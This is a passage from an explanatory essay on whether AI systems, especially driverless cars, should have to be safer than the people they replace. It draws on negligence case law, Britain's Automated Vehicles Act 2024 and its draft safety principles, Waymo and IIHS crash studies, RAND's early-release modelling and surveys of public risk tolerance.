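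A court can accept an accident that happens even though the person was careful. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a pedestrian's claim against an insurer, even though the insured driver had told police that he was "too busy" watching the traffic to notice pedestrians. *Motor insurer beats claim despite driver's 'too busy' remark to police* (Tez Romero, 2026) reports that the pedestrian had not proved that his driving fell below the required standard. A negligence standard for AI would therefore leave some people harmed by AI without compensation, as it already does for some people harmed by human drivers.

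### Drivers who are ill or drunk

The comparison with people is most complicated for impaired performance, because courts excuse some of it. In *Mansfield v Weetabix Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1997, a lorry missed a bend and crashed into a shop. The driver, Terence Tarleton, had a tumour he didn't know about, which lowered his blood sugar until his brain couldn't work properly.

The trial judge found Tarleton negligent, which made his employer liable for the damage. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Mansfield v Weetabix*. Lord Justice Leggatt said Tarleton should be compared with a reasonably competent driver who was unaware that he had a condition that impaired his driving. A stricter standard would have made Tarleton liable without fault.

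In the earlier case of *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), the driver had a stroke but kept some control of the car, and the judge held that only a complete loss of control would have excused him. The judges in the Weetabix case doubted that decision and based their own on whether the driver knew, or should have known, about his condition.

Drivers who know about their condition get no such excuse. In 2009 a New Zealand driver with diabetes had an attack of low blood sugar and drifted into a parked car. The Disputes Tribunal's *ADZ v ZVZ* (2010) emphasises that a driver with such a condition has to take particular care. Being drunk is no excuse either. In *Liddell v Middleton* (1995), which concerned a drunk pedestrian, the judge said that the pedestrian's actions were what counted. Stepping in front of a moving car is equally dangerous whether the person is drunk or sober.

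An AI company could try to rely on the Weetabix case by comparing an unknown fault in its system to Tarleton's unknown tumour. There are at least three problems with that:

- The company may be able to find the fault. If the insurance company had tested Fixed on flood questions, it would have discovered the weakness before any customer did. Tarleton had no comparable reason to test himself for a rare tumour.
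- The excuse can work only until somebody notices. After the first serious complaint about flood cover, the company is in the position of the driver who knows about his diabetes, and so is everybody else it has told.
- The court excused Tarleton from blame, but it didn't find his driving acceptable. The medical evidence, according to PastPaperHero's *Mansfield v Weetabix Ltd*, was that he would have stopped if he had realised what was happening.

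The last problem matters most to anyone deciding whether to use a system. The Weetabix case does not permit people with untreated low blood sugar to drive lorries, nor does it permit anyone to use an AI system that is known to fail as Tarleton did. Excusing Tarleton also left the owners of the shop, who had done nothing wrong, without compensation from Weetabix.

### A reasonable machine

When a machine rather than a person causes an injury, American courts are more likely to apply strict liability, under which the supplier of a defective product has to pay even if it was careful. Abbott argues that this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose a taxi company's drivers injure 100 people a year and are careless in half of the cases, so the company pays for 50. If self-driving taxis injured only 60 people, the supplier might have to pay for all 60, which is more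 than the company paid for its drivers even though fewer people were hurt.

Abbott proposes judging some machines by the standard for people. The supplier would first have to prove that its machine is safer, on average, than a reasonable person doing the same task. A court would then decide whether the machine's action would have been negligent if a person had done it. If so, the supplier would pay. The rule would apply only to jobs a person could do, so it would cover the software that steers a taxi but not the taxi's engine.

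The supplier could also lose this treatment. Abbott imagines a carmaker predicting that its self-driving cars will cause one death every 200 million miles. If injured people can show that the real figure is one every 50 million miles, the carmaker is strictly liable again.

A system's average performance only decides which rule applies, and a good average does not excuse a particular mistake. Abbott gives the example of a system that diagnoses disease better than doctors in general but is worse at finding lung cancer. If it misses a lung cancer that a doctor should have found, the supplier will probably be liable. The proposal separates whether the system is better than people overall from whether a particular failure was acceptable, which people arguing about AI tend to treat as the same question.

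The more radical half of Abbott's proposal is to judge human drivers against machines once the machines are safer and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. If a self-driving car would have stopped in 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no person could have reacted in time. Abbott would make exceptions where a machine was unavailable or too expensive, as a perfectly safe car would be if it cost a million dollars.

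Abbott points out that the law already treats below-average drivers this way, and that better machines would put everyone below average. This seems harsh on someone who did their best, though Mrs Weston may have been doing her best too. Eventually, courts would compare machines with other machines, for example by asking whether a Volvo would have stopped where an Audi hit someone. Abbott leaves open whether the comparison should be with the customary, the average or the safest technology, so courts would still have to choose a reference population, but of cars instead of people.

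A different approach would keep the reasonable person standard and hold that a reasonable person would have let the machine drive. Abbott rejects this with an example. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe on black ice, and a careful human driver skids on black ice and crashes. If the court asks what the machine would have done there, she will probably escape liability, because the machine would have crashed too. Under the reasonable person approach, the court would instead ask whether she should have been driving at all, and it may hold her liable even though driving herself was safer at that moment.

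*The Reasonable Robot Standard*, a review in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, finds Abbott's argument about liability persuasive. A serious objection to the argument is that negligence law judges conduct one case at a time, while product law can judge a whole design. A human driver's lapse of attention affects one journey, but the software behind a machine's action may be shared by thousands of other cars, and a decision that looks foolish in one case may be part of a sensible design.

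Suppose the software in one model of car brakes hard for anything that might be a child. Each year this saves 30 children from injury, but it also causes ten rear-end collisions when cars brake for plastic bags. If each collision led to a lawsuit, a court that asked whether a careful person would have braked for a plastic bag would say no, and the 30 children would not be part of any case because they were not hurt. A court judging the design could weigh those 30 children against the ten collisions, and could also ask whether a better camera would have prevented both the injuries and the collisions.

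Abbott replies that victims have a right to careful conduct however well designed the machine is, and that it should be easier to judge what a machine did than how it works. Both points have some force, particularly when even the developers can't explain a system's decision. But they are better reasons for making the supplier pay for the ten collisions than for concluding that the software is unsafe. Abbott concedes that people injured by machines would find it harder to get compensation than under strict liability, but answers that most would rather not be injured in the first place.

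A court can decide who pays for a crash without deciding whether the vehicle's design should be allowed on the road. Approval of the design has to come before the crash, and in Britain the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the careful and competent human driver a standard for that decision.

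## What have regulators of driverless cars decided?

Britain has spent years arguing about which human drivers a driverless car should have to match before it can go on the road.

The argument began with the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their joint report of January 2022 considered three standards, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). A driverless car might have to be:

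- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Suppose a driverless car goes through a green light and hits a van that has run a red one. Under the fault standard, the car is probably not at fault. Under the competent and careful standard, a regulator would ask whether a good driver would have seen the van coming and braked. Under the average standard, one crash can't show whether the car is safe enough, because only the total matters. The fault standard depends on somebody assigning fault, and courts often divide it, as the judge did between Haines and Talbott.

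Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government at the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

### The careful and competent driver

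The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The statement takes effect only once both Houses of Parliament approve it, and until then the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicles under the Act.

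A draft the government published in June 2026 sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The Department for Transport argues that this is still higher than the average, because the average includes people who can drive well but don't always take care, and people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. Under the draft, anyone who uses data about human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe should use data from drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules.

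Drunk drivers still matter to the Act's other aim, which is to make the roads safer. Whether that happens depends on who would otherwise have been driving, and some of those people would have been drunk.

A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard, requiring driverless vehicles to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also have a system for managing safety and present a structured argument, with evidence, that their vehicles are safe. In June 2026 the department still described the regulation as a draft and expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

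Britain's statement of safety principles isn't final either. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. The minister Simon Lightwood expects to put the final statement to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). His department expects the rest of the rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

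### How the average misleads

Even without a legal definition of a careful driver, the average driver is a poor substitute, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate. Suppose 90 drivers each have a crash rate of 1 and ten dangerous drivers each have a rate of 11. The mean rate is then (90 + 110) / 100 = 2. A driverless system with a rate of 1.5 would crash 25% less often than the mean. But it would crash 50% more often than the median driver, whose rate is 1, and more often than 90 of the 100 drivers.

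Whether the system makes the roads safer depends on whom it replaces.

| Drivers the system replaces | Total crashes before | Total crashes after |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Only the 10 dangerous drivers | 200 | 105 |
| Only the 90 safe drivers | 200 | 245 |

If everybody drives the same distance, the total falls as long as more than one in 20 of the people who switch are dangerous drivers. A robotaxi with a rate of 1.5 could do a lot of good if it mostly replaced drunk drivers on Saturday nights. The same system in a family car might make the roads more dangerous, even though its maker could truthfully advertise it as safer than the average driver.

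It is hard to say how closely real drivers resemble this example. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports that there are no public data from which to rank drivers by crash rate. The largest study to record people's everyday driving had 3,546 participants and only 1,148 crashes, so at least two-thirds of the participants never crashed. If they had all been equally safe and driven equally far, about 72% would have had no crashes just by luck, so this result is not strong evidence that a few bad drivers cause most crashes.

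There is better evidence that crash rates differ between groups. Respondents to the British government pointed out that 20% of collisions involve a driver aged 17 to 24, and that drivers get significantly safer in the months after passing their test. But this doesn't show how far the median driver's crash rate is below the mean.

Goodall estimated how much safer people are when they drive well, using a study that had cameras in the cars. Analysts examined 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Goodall calculated that people were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 18.7% of ordinary driving but only 12.3% of crashes. The overall crash rate was therefore about 1.5 times (0.187 / 0.123) the rate for this "model driving".

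| Type of driving | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Model driving | 13.5 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 |

Goodall writes that a vehicle as safe as the average driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober". This is true, but in these figures excluding drunk driving hardly changes the average, while excluding inattentive driving lowers it by a third. The study counted even bumps that did no damage, and drink probably matters more in fatal crashes. The last row suggests that people can do even better than model driving, although parents may also avoid driving their children at the most dangerous times.

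### Too low, too high or too vague

A year before it published the draft, the government asked for evidence on what the standard should be. The department describes the 80 responses it received in a separate document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that can detect more than people and don't get distracted. In their view, it implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths on the roads. Some also doubted that the public would accept driverless cars that were no safer than a good driver.

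Others feared that a higher standard would lengthen checks, raise costs and drive investment away from Britain. If driverless cars are safer than the people they replace, delaying them also leads to more deaths. One respondent worried that extremely cautious cars would irritate people, and another worried that such cars could make human drivers more aggressive.

The department's main reply to those who wanted a higher standard is that nobody has defined one. When it asked what better than careful and competent driving would look like, many answers, such as anticipating hazards, were also on the list for careful and competent driving. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a higher standard could require the same behaviour more often. If a careful driver notices 99 of every 100 pedestrians about to step into the road, a regulator could require a machine to notice 999 of every 1,000.

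The department considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest few per cent of them. It decided against this because Britain has no large driverless fleets to supply the data, and because collision figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. The rule of three gives an estimate of how many miles of driving such evidence would require. Goodall points out that many people never crash in their lives, so a target based on the safest drivers, such as the 99th percentile, might not allow a car to crash at all.

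The draft instead describes ten principles, most of them about good driving, such as obeying the law, anticipating hazards, slowing down in bad weather and driving predictably. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has helped adapt the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for systems that keep a car in its lane. The standard defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

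A regulator that checks a car's behaviour before it goes into service has to assume that good behaviour in tests will mean few crashes afterwards, and the department makes this assumption explicitly. Several respondents who disagreed with its account of careful automated driving said that driverless cars may vary less than people and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. Like Fixed, such a car could pass every test that missed its weak point. The department plans to monitor the cars' performance and publish a report each year, and the transport minister Justin Madders told MPs in November that monitoring would continue once vehicles were on the road.

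ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, calls the draft a strong foundation but asks for clear definitions and objective measures in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). According to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026), the Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft doesn't cover the competence of the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The standard of a careful human driver would be of little use if a mechanic had misaligned the car's camera.

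### Waymo's imaginary drivers

One way to make "careful and competent" measurable is to build a computer model of such a driver and put it in the same situations as the car. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has done this with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents how quickly a driver who is never drunk or tired and is always looking at the danger would respond, and what they would do to avoid a collision. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that a driver this consistent "does not exist in the human population".

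*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs fatal crashes from ten years of human driving in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. It then simulates these crashes with Waymo's system in place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move. In 16 of the simulations, a collision was still possible unless the system reacted, and the paper compares the system's reactions with NIEON's.

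| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Two collisions out of 16 is a small difference. The injury results are more convincing, because Waymo's system left a lower injury risk than NIEON in all 16 simulations. Overall, it left 7% of the original risk, compared with 16% for NIEON.

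The main limitation is that NIEON takes over only once the danger has begun, starting from whatever the driverless car was doing. If the car approaches a crossing too fast, so does NIEON, and the test measures only which of them reacts better. NIEON is therefore a model of an alert driver, but not necessarily of a careful one, who might have slowed down earlier.

In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD ("Reference Driver"), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. According to Waymo, ReD also models how a driver's expectations change as events unfold, how they deal with uncertainty about what other people will do, and whether they brake, swerve or do both. It is based on the idea that drivers try to minimise surprise. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road might slow down because a child could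 be following it.

Waymo writes that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the danger altogether, which would remove NIEON's main limitation. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can check whether the model drives as carefully as a good human driver. Their checks matter because Waymo helped create the standard and makes the cars that have to meet it. Its announcement of ReD doesn't include results for those cars.

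### How often driverless cars crash

The most useful independent study of real crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Crash reports for people and driverless cars aren't directly comparable. American companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of these incidents over about 50 million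 miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Driving into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle driving into the back | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researchers' judgements were subjective, which is a more serious worry, but they would have had to be wrong about roughly 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected involving driverless Waymo cars for Waymo to have the same crash rate as people. Waymo supplied the mileage, because American companies don't have to publish it. Most don't, so the study can't show how often other companies' cars crash.

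Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The researchers left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. They couldn't match the remaining roads exactly, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

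The injury figure makes Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside who could be hurt. The study also covers too few miles to show how often the cars kill people. They killed nobody, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

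Waymo's researchers report larger improvements. The British consultation cites their peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had. It also found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Another study used Waymo's data to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and found 92% fewer claims for injuries. Waymo's staff also wrote the NIEON study, so much of the evidence in Waymo's favour comes from the company itself. The IIHS result is reassuring because it comes from researchers who don't work for Waymo and used a different method.

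All these studies compare Waymo's cars with people as they actually drive, including drunk and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that, "on a limited scale", the cars are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe", because it doesn't show how the car compares with a person driving at their best.

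If careful driving reduces people's crashes by a third, as Goodall estimates, a careful driver would have 67 crashes for every 100 that average drivers have. Waymo's cars would have 32, about half as many as the careful driver. This comparison is rough because Goodall's crashes included much smaller bumps, and the true ratio could be quite different. But the gap is wide enough that Waymo probably meets the British standard on total crashes, at least on the roads the study covered.

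### Risk moved onto other people

Driverless cars could reduce total injuries while putting some people in more danger. For this reason, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, and the law professor William Widen object to judging the cars only by their net effect. Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians are seriously injured in a city each year, and after driverless cars arrive, the numbers change to 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. The total has fallen from 100 to 70, but serious injuries to pedestrians have doubled, and many of those pedestrians may never have ridden in a driverless car.

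The IIHS results are least certain for cyclists. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than human drivers'. With so few crashes, the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's figure of 82% fewer is outside that range, but it counts only crashes with injuries. The IIHS figure includes milder crashes, and companies had to report even very minor contact with a cyclist, which a human driver might never mention to the police. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but the IIHS results alone don't rule out that Waymo's cars are more dangerous to cyclists.

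The British government asked whether its principles should cover fairness between groups, and 85% of the 59 people and organisations that answered said yes. Some feared that sensors would miss children because of their height, or fail to recognise wheelchair users. Under the draft principles, driverless vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, but elsewhere in the consultation the department writes that better safety overall shouldn't come at any group's expense. The cars in the example would fail that stricter test. Under the draft wording, a regulator would have to decide whether 20 more injured pedestrians were proportionate to 50 fewer injured occupants.

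### The collision outside a school

The choice of standard can also determine whether a single crash counts as a success or a failure. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off, with cars double-parked and a crossing guard present. The child ran out from behind a parked SUV. The car braked before hitting the child, who had minor injuries and walked away. Teoh and colleagues report that the US National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a Waymo collision with a nine-year-old in a school zone.

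Waymo argued that the crash showed the safety benefit of its system, because a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of driverless cars, accepts that this is almost certainly true. But it also describes Koopman's objection that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child appeared, as good drivers do outside a school in the morning.

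Both arguments can be right. Suppose a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car, and every car slows by 7 metres per second each second when it brakes.

| | Speed when the child appears | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 25 mph | 0.3 seconds | Hits the child at about 13 mph |
| Alert person | 25 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at 25 mph |
| Careful person | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops just in time |

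These speeds are invented, not taken from the Santa Monica crash. They show that a driverless car can do much better than an alert person driving at the same speed and still hit a child whom a careful person, driving more slowly, would have avoided. A comparison with NIEON would cover only the first two rows, because NIEON would start at the driverless car's speed. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need to know how fast the car was approaching and how fast a careful driver would have gone.

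*Better Than Whom?* compares the careful driver with a professional, such as a bus driver, and takes seriously several objections to holding machines to that standard. One is that people may decide what was reasonable only after a crash, so no driverless car that hit someone could be found to have driven well. The essay replies that nobody needed hindsight to see the danger in Santa Monica, and that medicine and aviation judge their professionals without treating every bad outcome as proof of a mistake.

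Another objection is that companies' explanations for each crash will become rules, and fear of lawsuits will keep driverless cars off busy streets. The essay treats this objection as harder to dismiss, and gives the hypothetical example of robotaxis that run only on wide, empty roads after midnight. Its main concern is the harm from delay, because people who may be drunk or exhausted keep driving while companies work to meet a higher standard. But the essay also points out that this argument would justify any system with a better record than the average driver, however it behaved around children.

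The essay proposes strict rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during drop-off, roadworks and the streets around a stadium after a match. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car detected and how it responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every injury as proof of fault. For school zones, at least, the trade-off between safety and progress looks small. With its faster reactions, the driverless car in the table would only need to slow to 15 miles an hour to stop almost 5 metres short of the child.

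## Should an AI have to do better than the people it replaces?

Britain's draft standard would keep a driverless car off the road if it was slightly safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. If average drivers kept driving instead, some people would die in crashes that the car would have avoided. This is the main argument against holding a machine to a higher standard than the people it replaces.

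### The case for a lower bar

How much harm a system prevents or causes depends on what would happen without it:

change in harm = *N*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub>*h*<sub>0</sub>

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of times people do the task now and *h*<sub>0</sub> is the average harm each time. *N*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> are the same quantities once the system takes over. If the number of tasks stays the same, total harm falls whenever *h*<sub>1</sub> is lower than *h*<sub>0</sub>, even if a careful person would have done better than the system. *h*<sub>0</sub> has to include the harm from people's lapses, because the system replaces those too.

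Drunk drivers' crashes are harm that a driverless car could prevent, though they don't excuse the car's own crashes. Suppose someone leaving a bar is ten times as likely to crash as a sober driver, and their only other way home is a driverless car that is three times as likely to crash as a sober driver. No regulator should license that car for general use, but it would cut this person's risk of crashing by 70%. A low-performer baseline is right for this journey, but it wouldn't be if the person could take a taxi.

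The same reasoning applies to a patient who can't get to a doctor, because a rule that AI advice must be as good as a doctor's doesn't help them. In the study of medical advice described earlier, the worst models made severe errors in fewer cases than an adviser that only offered reassurance, so such a patient might gain even from one of them. But those models made a larger total number of severe errors than that adviser, so a system can fail even this low standard.

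It can be hard to say what would have happened without the AI. A village without a clinic may have no alternative to an AI adviser this year, but the adviser could become a reason not to build a clinic over the next ten years. People in the nearest town might also start using it instead of the doctor they already have.

### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gives the best-known estimate of the harm a high standard could do. They compared allowing the sale of driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

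The model uses assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly they will switch to driverless cars, whether the new cars will make them travel more, and how fast both kinds of car will get safer to estimate the deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. If total mileage stays the same, the proportion of deaths prevented is roughly the driverless cars' share of the miles multiplied by how much safer they are. For example, cars that are 50% safer and drive 40% of the miles prevent 20% of deaths.

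Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting for safer autonomous vehicles never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million extra deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
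| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | By launch in 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the difference comes directly from the cars being 10% safer. If such cars drove 10% of the miles, they would prevent 1% of road deaths, or about 370 of the 37,000 in the United States in 2016. The early cars save many more lives because they become nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale, and by then many people have already bought them.

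The estimate therefore depends on how much the cars need widespread use to improve. Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that they would improve rapidly without it. Waymo's record since then is some evidence against that view. The company's cars achieved the low crash rates described earlier over about 50 million driverless miles, which is less than 1% of what Americans drive in a day. That record comes from only four cities, so it doesn't show that a car for sale everywhere would improve as quickly. But it suggests a third policy, in which a company learns from a small fleet before anyone sells the cars widely.

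*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), by Kalra and Groves, documents a model that calculates the consequences of a user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Kalra told RAND that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. At the time, Kalra's spouse was president of a robotics company developing driverless vehicles, though RAND states that this did not influence the report.

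### When the same system helps and harms

The model's documentation lists no assumption about which drivers will switch. Who switches can determine whether a system does any good, as it did for the imaginary driverless car that was safer than the average driver but not the median one. A system can even be worse than the average worker and still reduce harm, if the workers it replaces are worse than it is.

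Suppose a pharmacy chain employs 100 people with equal workloads to check prescriptions. Ninety of them each miss 10 harmful errors a year, and the other ten each miss 60. An AI system with one person's workload would miss 20.

| What the system does | Harmful errors missed each year |
|---|---|
| Replaces nobody | 1,500 |
| Replaces the worst ten checkers | 1,100 |
| Replaces all 100 checkers | 2,000 |
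| Replaces the worst ten and does three times their work | 1,500 |

The system reduces harm as long as more than one in five of the people it replaces come from the worst tenth. A successful trial with the worst ten checkers would not justify replacing the rest. The chain might still be tempted to replace them, because running the software in 100 jobs may cost little more than running it in ten.

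If the chain uses the cheap system to open more pharmacies, as in the last row, the extra errors cancel the whole improvement. But some of the new customers might otherwise have had no pharmacy nearby, so those errors have to be weighed against what these customers gain.

Even replacing only the worst ten may not be the best choice, because hiring ten ordinary checkers instead would reduce the chain's total to 1,000. The worst workers are the right baseline only if they would otherwise keep their jobs.

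Real comparisons go wrong when the system and the people do different work. Tesla's figures implied that its cars crashed 43% less often with Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, than with only basic safety features switched on. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated that 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of the other miles. In a large study of ordinary driving, crashes were about twice as common per mile on the slower roads. If Autopilot made no difference to safety at all, its crash rate relative to the other driving would be

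(0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) ≈ 0.63

The roads alone would therefore make Autopilot look 37% safer. After allowing for them, Goodall found that its advantage shrank to 10%.

Goodall also estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be 11% higher if its owners had the same ages as American drivers in general. Based on age alone, Tesla owners should therefore crash about 10% less than average. If they were the first to buy RAND's hypothetical car, which is 10% safer than the average driver, it would hardly reduce their crashes.

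### More driving, and risk to other people

Koopman, the safety engineer who objects to judging driverless cars by their net effect, thinks harm per person matters more than harm per mile. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman warns that cheap driverless travel could increase traffic and draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer. If a car is 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit. A reader replied that the extra journeys also benefit the people who make them, such as those who couldn't travel before. That is a good reason for passengers to accept some added risk, but a weaker one for the other people endangered by the journeys, who get nothing from them.

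Kalra defends early release by comparing self-driving cars with new human drivers. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, she said that society sets a fairly low standard for licensing new drivers because they need to be on the road to become good. Koopman's essay contains a reply to this argument. Eighteen-year-olds are a small share of drivers, they mature within a few years, and other people often compensate for their mistakes. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous. The comparison with new drivers is therefore a better argument for releasing a small fleet than a large one.

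Driverless cars have also been compared to treatments in medical trials. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who thinks the evidence for driverless cars is strong enough to justify expanding their use quickly, just as doctors stop a trial early when a treatment is clearly working. He also quotes a writer who objects that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. Several readers replied that a trial does exactly this when it compares deaths among people who receive the drug with deaths among those who don't. They are right about the statistics, but patients agree to take part in a trial and may benefit from the drug, while a pedestrian has no say in whether a driverless car comes down the street.

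Pedestrians may not see it that way. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists had a more favourable view of driverless cars than drivers did. This is understandable, since human drivers already put them at risk without their consent. Their opinion doesn't settle whether a particular car is safer for them, which still has to be measured.

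Koopman proposes several minimum requirements instead of one very high one. A driverless car would have to cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, and put no group of road users at substantially greater risk, among other conditions. A good result on one requirement couldn't make up for failing another. Once a car met them all, Koopman would not make it wait until it was perfect. He and Kalra therefore agree that perfection is the wrong standard, but he would reject some cars that are better than the average driver.

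### How much safer people want machines to be

Most survey respondents want machines to be considerably safer than people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They asked each person whether various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, were acceptable. Some people answered about human-driven cars and others about self-driving cars. The risk from self-driving cars had to be four to five times lower for the same share of people to accept it.

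Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found a similar ratio between the death rates that people in South Korea would accept from human-driven and self-driving cars. Half of the Korean participants would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars and 0.22 from self-driving cars. But South Korea had about 8.5 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, so participants considered the existing risk from human drivers unacceptable too. To satisfy half of them, self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as existing traffic.

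Most people use the roads anyway, so their answers are a poor guide to the risk they will tolerate. People also find it hard to have a firm opinion about the difference between one death in 100,000 people and one in a million. Both groups had this difficulty, so the ratio of four or five is more informative than either limit.

People also demand more of self-driving cars because they compare the cars with themselves. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most American drivers in an online sample thought they were safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or even allow it on public roads.

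In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% of the people asked about self-driving cars said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

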